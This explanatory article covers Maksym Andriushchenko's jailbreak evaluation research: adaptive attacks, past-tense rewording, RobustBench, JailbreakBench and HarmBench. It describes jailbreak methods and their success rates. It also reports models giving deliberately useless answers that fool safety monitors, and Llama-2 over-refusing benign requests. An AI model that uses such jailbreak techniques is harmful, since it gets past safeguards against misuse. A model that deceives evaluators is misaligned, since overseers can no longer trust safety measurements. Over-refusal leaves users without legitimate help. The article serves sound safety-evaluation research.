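# Maksym Andriushchenko on applying the evaluation lessons of adversarial machine learning to language model safety

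## What image classifiers taught about testing defenses

Maksym Andriushchenko is a machine learning researcher who leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, both in Germany. He received his doctorate in 2024 from EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. According to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Maksym Andriushchenko*, he was also a chapter lead for the International AI Safety Report 2026, and DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have used benchmarks he co-authored.

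Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. A prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway is a jailbreak. Andriushchenko argues that anyone testing these safeguards should look to an older field, the study of images altered to fool image classifiers, where researchers learned through repeated mistakes how to test a defense. He draws three claims from that history: weak tests overstate robustness, a defense has to be tested against attacks designed specifically against it, and researchers need shared benchmarks to know whether their field is making progress.

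Andriushchenko connects image classifiers to large language models (LLMs) in the slides of a talk on September 5, 2025. He shows a picture that a classifier labels a cat with 92% confidence. After a tiny change to the picture, the same classifier labels it a vending machine with 99% confidence. The next heading is "Similarly, LLM safety guardrails are also brittle." On a later slide, he lists image and language-model benchmarks together and calls comprehensive benchmarks "key for steering progress in AI safety."

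The slides present this only as an analogy; he gives the reasons for it in his papers and thesis. In the conclusions of his thesis, *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* (2024), Andriushchenko planned to use the thesis's lessons to address the weaknesses of generative models, partly through more thorough automated evaluation. By the end of that year, he had reported in EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024) that running existing attacks on language models without adapting them "generally leads to a significant overestimation of robustness."

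### Why a weak attack flatters a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone changes slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can measure anything, and the threat model supplies it: a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. In the most studied setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may move each color value in the picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers chose that limit so that the correct label stays the same. In symbols, a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if

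$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255,$$

where $f(\cdot)_c$ is the score that the classifier gives to class $c$, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single color value.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every change the threat model allows. It is hard to measure because there are too many allowed changes to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and most of them have 17 permitted settings (up to 8 steps up, up to 8 down, or no change), so the number of combinations has more than 3,700 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy under limits of this kind is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

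Testers therefore attack the model and count the survivors. An attack is a search among the allowed changes for one that fools the classifier. If the search finds one, that settles the matter for that image: the classifier is not robust there. If the search comes back empty, either no such change exists or the search missed it, and the tester cannot tell which. So

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images where the attack missed}.$$

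Any attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, because it may fail on images where a stronger attack would succeed. Suppose that 300 images out of 1,000 are truly robust. An attack that fools the classifier on 690 of the other 700 leaves 310 classified correctly, so the tester reports 31%. If the attack fools it on only 200, the tester reports 80% for the same model. Weak attacks therefore always favor the defender, which is awkward because the inventors of a defense often run the test themselves.

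The same logic applies to jailbreaks, but in the opposite direction, because testers there report how often the attack succeeds. In *JailbreakBench*, a language model benchmark that Andriushchenko co-wrote, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

Certification methods prove that no allowed change to a given image can fool the classifier, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave certification out of their benchmark because its bounds are often far below the actual robust accuracy, especially for models trained without it.

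### Defenses that only stopped the attack

An attack can fail because it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size, but the defense can also cause the failure. Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each color value would raise or lower the classifier's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error most, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. A defense can make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing any adversarial examples. The attack then changes the image in unhelpful directions or barely changes it, so it finds few of the adversarial examples that exist, and the reported accuracy under attack is misleadingly high.

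Andriushchenko's papers credit earlier researchers with this discovery. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named the problem in the title of their paper, "Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security." Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote recommendations for evaluating defenses, including warning signs that a reported figure is too high. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then examined defenses whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. They broke many of these defenses with new adaptive attacks.

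Andriushchenko therefore inherited his insistence on adaptive attacks. In his thesis he calls them the "gold standard," citing Tramèr and colleagues. His own contribution starts from the practical objection that adaptive attacks take too much manual trial and error for anyone to run them on every new defense. By 2021 the literature on adversarial examples had passed 3,000 papers. In the thesis he asks how much of the testing a fixed, automatic procedure could take over.

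### RobustBench

Andriushchenko developed RobustBench with Francesco Croce and six other co-authors. It combines a public leaderboard of image classifiers, a library of the models, and one common test. Two earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, closed on fixed dates and so captured only the best defenses at the time. Another project, RobustML, had no baseline attack and relied entirely on outsiders to submit evaluations, but too few people did. To avoid these problems, Croce and colleagues wanted every entry to get a minimum level of testing automatically, with room for people to add attacks they devised themselves.

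The minimum test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Two of them follow the gradient, using different measures of the classifier's error, and adjust their own step sizes. A third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The fourth, Square Attack, comes from Andriushchenko, Croce, Nicolas Flammarion and Hein. It uses no gradients, but tries random changes and keeps those that help. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to change enough to fool the classifier. AutoAttack needs no tuning for a new model, so testers can't accidentally weaken it by tuning it badly. For almost all the models that Croce and colleagues checked, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. They also run AutoAttack independently of the people who submit a model.

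A fixed test can only be fair to defenses on which it works, so RobustBench turns three kinds away:

- Classifiers with zero gradients, for instance because they round their inputs to a few coarse values. Gradient attacks get no direction to follow, and the attacks that do without gradients tend to be weaker.
- Classifiers that use randomness. Their gradients are noisy, and the same image may get a different label on each run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
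- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem of their own for every input. Calculating a gradient through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive, and testers usually have to build an attack by hand.

Croce and colleagues suspect that defenses of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, though they note that randomness can help. They accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard, and say they would lift it if a reliable standard test appeared. The tradeoff seems reasonable, but it matters for the wider argument because AutoAttack's good record comes from defenses that had already been screened for being testable in this way.

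For the entries that qualify, outsiders can submit adaptive evaluations. The leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, and ranks models by the lower figure. It also flags results that may be unreliable, building on a warning sign from Carlini and colleagues. An attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who cannot. If Square Attack, which works without gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks have finished, the gradients were probably misleading, and AutoAttack prints a warning.

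### From 524 images to 74

A CIFAR-10 classifier by Xiao and colleagues led to the flag. Their paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack, which ran last, had cut it by more than 10%. That drop prompted Croce and colleagues to try a very simple adaptive attack. They ran Square Attack again from many random starting points instead of one, which reduced robust accuracy to 7.40%.

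| Evaluation | Robust accuracy | Images still classified correctly, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% | 524 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% | 185 |
| Square Attack with repeated restarts | 7.40% | 74 |

The original evaluation overstated the model's robustness by at least 450 images in every 1,000. The gap could be larger, because 74 is only an upper bound that a better attack might lower. AutoAttack, a static attack that runs unchanged against every defense, accounted for 339 of those 450 images, about three quarters. Attacks succeeded on the other 111 only after someone noticed that the result looked odd and changed the test. Stopping at AutoAttack would have made the model look at least two and a half times as robust as it is.

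But this was the worst case on the leaderboard and, at the time, the only flagged entry. When the leading model's developers added another attack to AutoAttack, the model's robust accuracy fell only from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Like the other top entries, that model used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them. AutoAttack, a static test, therefore gave figures close to the best available for adversarially trained models, but was badly off for one unusual defense whose gradients could mislead an attacker.

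The benchmark also showed which ideas worked best, as its designers had hoped. Croce and colleagues found that several published defenses had highly inflated figures, and that variants of adversarial training, a method already in wide use, still performed best. A reader comparing the original papers, each of which used its own attack, could easily have concluded otherwise.

### RobustBench in 2026

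In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about seven points above the 2021 leader. It still misclassified more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

The entry just below it repeats the Xiao case on a smaller scale. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an extra operation to a finished, adversarially trained network, here the first-placed model itself. Under AutoAttack, the addition appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. A further attack cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the addition. That attack used a technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper for getting a usable gradient past a component that blocks it. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, which covers a hundred classes instead of ten, shows the same pattern, with 42.67% without MeanSparse, 44.78% with it under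 AutoAttack, and 42.25% after the further attack. All these figures are upper bounds, so they remove the evidence that MeanSparse improves a model but do not prove that it makes one worse. The further attack lowered the scores by only a couple of points, but that is enough to decide first place on a mature leaderboard.

The superseded score is still in use. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives only its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. The field also seems to have slowed. Bunzel counted 186 robust models across four of RobustBench's tracks, compared with 101 entries on the same tracks in the benchmark's paper, but the newest on the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2024. Even the ten most robust models on that track are still, on average, nearly six points less accurate on unaltered pictures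 than the best ordinary classifier.

The benchmark measures resistance only to the attacks in its threat model. Croce and colleagues write that a good score does not guarantee a model's safety in the real world, because small changes to color values and common forms of image damage may not represent everything a realistic attacker could do. For example, someone who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on the object.

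They nevertheless expected its structure and principles to apply beyond image classification, including possibly to natural language processing, though they said experts in each domain would have to help. Half a decade later, *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (2026) credits standardized attacks such as AutoAttack with largely resolving the evaluation problem for image classifiers, but finds no equivalent for jailbreaks, where reliable attacks are considerably harder to design. In Andriushchenko's first large study of jailbreaks, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), he, Croce and Flammarion manually adapted their attacks to the models they were testing.

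## The case for adaptive attacks on language models

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion presented that study in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their attacks obtained harmful answers to every harmful request they tested, an attack success rate of 100%, on twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and on Anthropic's Claude models. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the safeguards of late 2026, but the reasoning about how to test a safeguard does not depend on the models tested.

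### What makes an attack adaptive

An appendix to the paper defines an adaptive attack more exactly, as one that depends on the defense $D$ as well as the model $M$. One can write a static attack as $A(M)$ and an adaptive one as $A(M, D)$.

A static attack is easy to mistake for an adaptive one because it can still respond to the model it targets. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic attack from 2023, uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model less likely to refuse. It finds different strings for different models and was among the strongest attacks of its time, but it is still static because nobody changes its procedure in response to the defense. If a developer adds a filter that blocks strings of gibberish, GCG keeps producing gibberish and the filter keeps blocking it. The success rate drops to near zero, but the tester has learned only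 that this filter stops GCG. An adaptive attacker would start by working out what the filter lets through.

For most models in the study, the defense was refusal training, which is part of the model itself. Adapting an attack then means finding where a particular model's training left gaps. In the study, different models were vulnerable to different styles of prompt, and some had weaknesses created by their APIs. In some settings, the researchers also had to use what they already knew about the target to narrow an automatic search. Andriushchenko told EPFL in December 2024 that "no single approach worked sufficiently well," and concluded that testers need both static and adaptive attacks.

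### Three models that looked safer than they were

The authors used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing collection. GPT-4 acted as the judge, rating each answer from 1 to 10. Only a 10, which meant the answer fully did what the request asked, counted as a successful jailbreak.

| Model | First result | Intermediate result | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 6% | 61% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0% | – | 100% |
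| GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 100% |

R2D2 is the closest parallel to the image classifiers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built it by adversarial training, using GCG to keep improving a pool of 180 attack prompts against the model as it learned to refuse them. In *HarmBench* (2024), they reported that GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama-2-Chat. They also warned that the gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that developers might have to train against several attacks.

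That warning proved right. The best earlier attack succeeded against R2D2 61% of the time, compared with 6% for GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues then noticed that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to one style of prompt, built their attack around it, and reached 100%. Switching from GCG to another published attack therefore accounts for 55 of the 94 percentage points gained, and adaptation accounts for the other 39. The split is rough because the 6% comes from HarmBench's own requests and judge. Still, a tester who had tried more of the existing attacks would already have known that R2D2 was vulnerable.

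On Llama-2-Chat, a hand-written prompt that the authors reused for every request had a 0% success rate. Adding an automatic random search similar to Square Attack raised it to 100%. This is weaker evidence for adaptivity, because a tester could run much the same search on any model. Part of the gain came from a stronger attack rather than a more tailored one. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% to 72% and then to 100% as the authors reworked the attack. For both models, anyone who stopped after the first test would have reported a perfect defense.

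### The past tense

A few months later, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reported a much simpler gap. The paper used a separate language model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 57% after one rewording and 88% after up to 20. With Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the final figure was 65%. On R2D2, the rate rose from 23% to 98% with GPT-4 as the judge.

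They also tried a transfer attack, meaning an attack found on one model and reused on another. The strings came from GCG, run against an open model called Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B as the judge for both attacks, the results were:

| Model | Transferred GCG strings | Past-tense rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 65% |

Tests with the known attack suggest that OpenAI nearly solved the problem in its newer model, but that model looks worse than its predecessor when tested with the new attack.

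This gap was easy to fix once it was known. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. On requests held back from training, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. If tested only with past-tense rewording, the repaired model would get a perfect score, much as R2D2 did against GCG, and the tester would not know what other gaps remained.

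By the definition above, past-tense rewording is a static attack, since it works the same way on every model. The study is therefore good evidence that a narrow test overstates safety, but it does not show that the better test has to be adaptive, because a new static attack was enough to reveal the overstatement.

### Why a perfect attack settles more than a failed one

A low attack success rate on a language model, like high robust accuracy on an image classifier, gives only an upper bound on robustness, and it may only mean that the attack was weak. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude in their appendix that a success rate of 100% proves the evaluation accurate, since no better attack could raise it, while any lower rate is open to doubt unless a formal guarantee supports it.

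It also explains why the authors aimed for perfect scores. GPT-4o was already plainly vulnerable at a 72% attack success rate, so reaching 100% adds little to what anyone knows about how dangerous the model is. But it shows that the test no longer underestimated the problem.

The proof works only if every counted success is real. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write out what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. With one attempt per request, the expected result is

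$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Errors of that size can by themselves make a mediocre attack look perfect if the attacker has many tries, but not if it has only one. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly marks 5% of its harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. After 10 attempts at a request, there is a 40% chance that the judge has marked at least one answer as harmful. After 100 attempts, the chance is 99%, so the attack would score almost perfectly even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

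This matters most for Claude 2.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a success rate of 14% with one try per request, 64% with ten and 100% with a hundred, but also about 20% false positives for this model. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's characteristic harmless way of responding for a jailbreak, which rarely happened with other models. Its 100% is therefore the least reliable of the perfect scores, and the three success rates don't establish how many of the 50 requests the model really answered.

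Fifty requests is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the harmful requests people might make, 50 successes out of 50 would be reasonable evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the true rate is above about 94%. But they come from a single collection. In a further test with 100 requests and a stricter judge, success rates ranged from 78% to 93%, depending on the model. The drop could come from either the change in requests or the change in judge. By the authors' own reasoning, these lower figures don't show whether the models can resist the remaining requests or a better attack would have succeeded.

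### Persistence and usefulness

Repeated attempts are a separate problem, even when the judge is perfect. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, someone who asks 392 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a published comparison that allowed one attack 392 answers per request and the other only one, so the first attack looked much better.

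They also tested how often simply repeating a request would work. They put 160 requests from another study to Llama-2-Chat 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. The earlier study had measured 88% for the method of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, although with a different judge. This makes it harder to credit that method's success to clever adaptation. The requests partly explain the high rate, since many were not really harmful and the model had answered 31% of them on the first try. Even so, researchers who claim that adaptation made the difference should give the unadapted attack as many tries as the adapted one.

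This objection weakens the asymmetry less. A safeguard that breaks under repeated requests fails at least against attackers who can keep asking. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons between success rates, but they exempt red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) used as an "existence proof." The perfect scores mostly serve as existence proofs.

It is less certain that a jailbroken answer would help anyone do harm. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests in the past tense for OpenAI's o1-preview, the attack succeeded on 78% of them with GPT-4 as the judge and 50% with Llama-3 70B. But many of the answers were of limited use to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. The AdvBench requests have a related weakness. One of HarmBench's authors spent ten minutes searching Google for the answers to 20 of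 them and found half. A perfect score on such requests shows that refusal training failed, which is what the attacks were meant to test, but it does not measure how much danger the failure creates.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2026), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, including Andriushchenko, found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or useless in practice. These answers fooled every output-only monitor the researchers tested, so an attack could score a 100% success rate against a model that had in effect refused every time. More capable models were better at producing such answers. The researchers could detect the deception reliably with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but a judge given only the answer has no access to that activity.

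So "proof" is too strong a word unless someone has confirmed that the answers are real. A high success rate with checked answers is still strong evidence that a safeguard fails. A low success rate is weak evidence that the safeguard works, and this evidence gets stronger only as more capable attackers try and fail.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

For image classifiers, the threat model at least defines what a formal guarantee has to cover. In his September 2025 slides, Andriushchenko lists the equivalent for language models as an open question: "how would meaningful guarantees look like for LLMs?" An attacker can write anything in a prompt, so there is no obvious limit on the inputs a guarantee would have to cover.

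SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that rarely holds in practice, because the success rate declines gradually rather than dropping straight to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from how existing attacks behave. This is more realistic, but a guarantee fitted to known attacks may not hold for an attack designed to survive altered characters.

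Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a certificate that covers every variant of a prompt within a set number of changes. Their method builds on random deletion: the model sees many copies of the prompt, each with a different random part missing, and the defense relies on what most copies lead to. If a prompt has $n$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker has changed $r$, then the chance that a copy contains none of the changed words is

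$$\binom{n-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 20 of 100 words are kept in each copy, an attacker who changes 3 words leaves about half of the copies untouched, but changing 20 leaves fewer than 1% untouched, and the guarantee no longer holds. Keeping fewer words would protect against more changes, but the model would have even less text to work from, and Cheng and colleagues already need extra training to help it handle incomplete text. In their experiments on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

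That guarantee holds against an attacker who can change only a few words, but not against one who rewrites the whole request, which can take little ingenuity, as past-tense rewording shows. Andriushchenko's question remains open, and for now a low attack success rate is convincing only if the attacks tried were strong.

### Three levels of testing

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recommend testing defenses with standardized attacks, adaptive attacks and human red teaming. Standardized attacks take the least effort and allow comparisons between models, and RobustBench already combined them with adaptive attacks for image classifiers. Human red teamers write their own prompts and can find attacks that nobody has thought to automate. Their work matters more for language models than for image classifiers, because anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a jailbreak.

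EPFL reported that Google DeepMind drew on the work when developing Gemini 1.5, and Andriushchenko said the company had used the findings to evaluate its own models.

Andriushchenko sees promise in defenses that look for harm in what a model is producing. He and Flammarion argue that rejecting harmful outputs seems easier than patching every input that might lead to one. A harmful request can be worded in countless ways, but any useful answer to it must contain the harmful information in some form. They mention detectors that read the finished answer, probes that look for signs of harm inside the model, and representation rerouting, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce something harmful. Andriushchenko helped develop Circuit Breakers, a version of representation rerouting.

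The findings on strategic dishonesty are less of a problem for output-based defenses than for evaluation. If a detector mistakes a useless answer for a dangerous one, it blocks an answer that was no use anyway, but if a judge makes that mistake, the evaluation counts a jailbreak that never happened. But an attacker who knows about a detector can search for harmful answers it misses, so these defenses need adaptive testing as much as refusal training does.

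## JailbreakBench and what a benchmark can standardize

Two of Andriushchenko's claims are in tension. An adaptive attack changes with each defense, but a benchmark is useful because it tests every entry in the same way. If testers build a new attack for each defense, one defense may score better than another only because its tester tried less hard. Running the same attack on every defense makes the scores comparable, but they may all overstate how robust the defenses are.

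His two benchmarks resolve this in opposite ways. RobustBench tests every classifier with the same attack, AutoAttack, and excludes the kinds of classifier that AutoAttack tests badly. JailbreakBench, which Chao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, accepts any attack and any defense. It instead standardizes the requests (100 harmful and 100 benign), the judge, and the scoring, and it keeps a public archive of attack results.

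### What JailbreakBench fixes

Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak for a harmful goal $G$ as any prompt $P$ for which

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}.$$

The prompt can be any text of any length, so the definition depends entirely on the judge.

The 100 harmful requests fall into ten equal categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, including fraud, malware and disinformation. The team wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Many older collections contained duplicates or impossible tasks, so the team wanted each request to be distinct and possible to fulfill in text. Every harmful request has a benign counterpart on the same topic. One harmful request asks for help setting up a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations.

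The archive stores each attack's prompts and settings, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Many researchers had kept their prompts private, and websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline, so nobody could check or reuse the results. Publishing working jailbreaks is risky, but Chao and colleagues argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines already offer most of the information requested, and that developers can train models on the archived prompts to make them safer. They showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

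But an adaptive attack becomes static once it is archived. Anyone can rerun it, and a developer can block those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell substantially after the archive's release, probably because of safety patches.

### Choosing the judge

To choose a judge, the team compared six candidates on 300 answers. Two hundred came from jailbreak attempts, and the other 100 were harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labeled each answer, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote counted as correct.

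| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Harmless answers marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching looks for set phrases in an answer, while the other judges are language models. The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 answers were real jailbreaks and 190 were harmless. String matching therefore marked about 122 harmless answers as jailbreaks. Llama-3 70B made 28 mistakes and GPT-4 made 29, so they were about equally accurate. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3 70B because its weights are public. OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time, and running it is expensive.

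The Llama-3 70B judge misclassifies 11.6% of harmless answers as harmful. At that rate, about 12 of every 100 failed attacks would count as successes, but two of the attacks that the team tested on Llama-2 scored exactly 0%. The judge apparently makes few mistakes on plain refusals and more on harmless answers that look harmful. To stop attackers from exploiting these mistakes, the rules forbid submitted attacks and defenses from using the judge, and the organizers may check entries by hand.

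The benchmark also helps explain why the attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion did worse here than on their original 50 requests. Those 50 came from AdvBench, as did 18 of the benchmark's requests, and on those 18 the attack still succeeded every time against three of the four models. The new requests therefore seem to account for more of the drop than the new judge does, although 18 is a small sample.

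### HarmBench's fixed set of attacks

*HarmBench* standardizes the attacks as well. It identified at least nine different test setups in ten earlier papers, which made their results almost impossible to compare. With the string-matching judges common at the time, changing the length of the model's answer could shift an attack's success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and JailbreakBench uses 150 by default. The two benchmarks also use different requests and judges, so it is hard to predict a score on one from a score on the other.

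Running HarmBench's 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses revealed patterns that separate papers would have hidden. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. A leaderboard that lets contributors choose their own attacks can easily have too many gaps for such comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, because researchers can develop attacks and defenses together under controlled conditions.

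Chao and colleagues object that the right attack probably differs between defenses, so they standardize how to evaluate a defense but leave the attack open. This matters most for test-time defenses, which are safeguards added to a finished model, such as an input filter, because an existing set of attacks is unlikely to include one designed to get past a new filter. HarmBench's experiments focus on defenses trained into the model itself.

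HarmBench also ranks models by their average attack success rate, which is questionable for a security test because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Adding weak attacks to the set also makes every model look safer. Croce and colleagues had already criticized an earlier image benchmark for averaging, and RobustBench ranks classifiers by their lowest known robust accuracy. HarmBench does publish the result for each attack, so readers can look up the worst case.

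### What the Llama-2 results can show

JailbreakBench's first results include four attacks on the smallest Llama-2-Chat model, with and without test-time defenses. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise prompts. The Jailbreak Chat template is a hand-written prompt that was popular online. The other two attacks are GCG and the prompt with random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion.

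| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat template | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | 90% | 73% | 25% | 0% |

A tester who had only the first three attacks would have concluded that Llama-2 without a defense resists at least 97% of harmful requests. The average success rate over all four attacks is 23%, which is also far below the 90% that a capable attacker can achieve.

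The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as gibberish. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters and, judging by the bottom row, looks clearly the best of the defenses.

However, these were transfer attacks. Chao and colleagues found the prompts by attacking Llama-2 on its own, then reused them unchanged on the defended versions. With $A(M)$ again standing for an attack that takes no account of the defense $D$,

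$$\text{worst-case success rate on } (M, D) \;\ge\; \text{success rate of } A(M) \text{ on } (M, D).$$

A defense's worst case is the success rate of the strongest possible attack, including attacks designed for that defense. So, setting aside judge errors, the perplexity filter leaves at least 73% of the requests open to attack, and Erase-and-Check leaves at least 25%. For SmoothLLM the result is "at least 0%," which would be true of any defense, including one that has no effect.

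Results on other models suggest that SmoothLLM may be weaker than it looks. Behind the same defense, the random-search attack succeeded on 68% of requests to Vicuna and 56% to GPT-4. The results probably differ because the attack on Llama-2 depends on a string of characters found by random search, which SmoothLLM's changes are likely to ruin. The attack on Vicuna needed an average of only two queries, so it relied much less on the search. With a simpler defense that removes words not found in a dictionary, the attack likewise succeeded on 0% of requests to Llama-2 and 91% to Vicuna. The 0% on Llama-2 may therefore mean only that the defense broke one fragile string.

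An attack designed for Llama-2 and SmoothLLM together could settle the question, but Chao and colleagues did not build one. They describe their test as "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and hope that easy access to the defenses will encourage others to build adaptive attacks. JailbreakBench thus began with defense scores from a kind of test that its creators consider inadequate. The benchmark does not prescribe an attack, so a better test is possible, but someone still has to carry it out.

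### Limits and uptake

JailbreakBench covers only text, although many models also accept images and other inputs. It also bars attackers from changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and from prefilling (supplying the beginning of the model's answer). Andriushchenko (2025) lists prefilling in his slides as one of the stronger attacks to come out of his work on evaluation. A good score on the benchmark may therefore not hold for a service that allows prefilling.

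The benign requests are meant to catch models that score well by refusing everything. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so at least some of its resistance to attack may come from overcaution. The organizers flag a model or defense only if it refuses more than 90% of the benign requests, so one that refuses 89 out of 100 would pass. They present this as a quick check and recommend fuller tests of a model's usefulness. Some of the benign requests are borderline, and developers might reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer them.

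Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using the requests, the archived jailbreaks and the judge's instructions.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboard in 2026. The site and code use free hosting, and Chao and colleagues expected the community to do much of the work by submitting new attacks and defenses. RobustML had struggled with the same approach. JailbreakBench at least started with four attacks and five defenses, but the four models in its original framework are long out of date.

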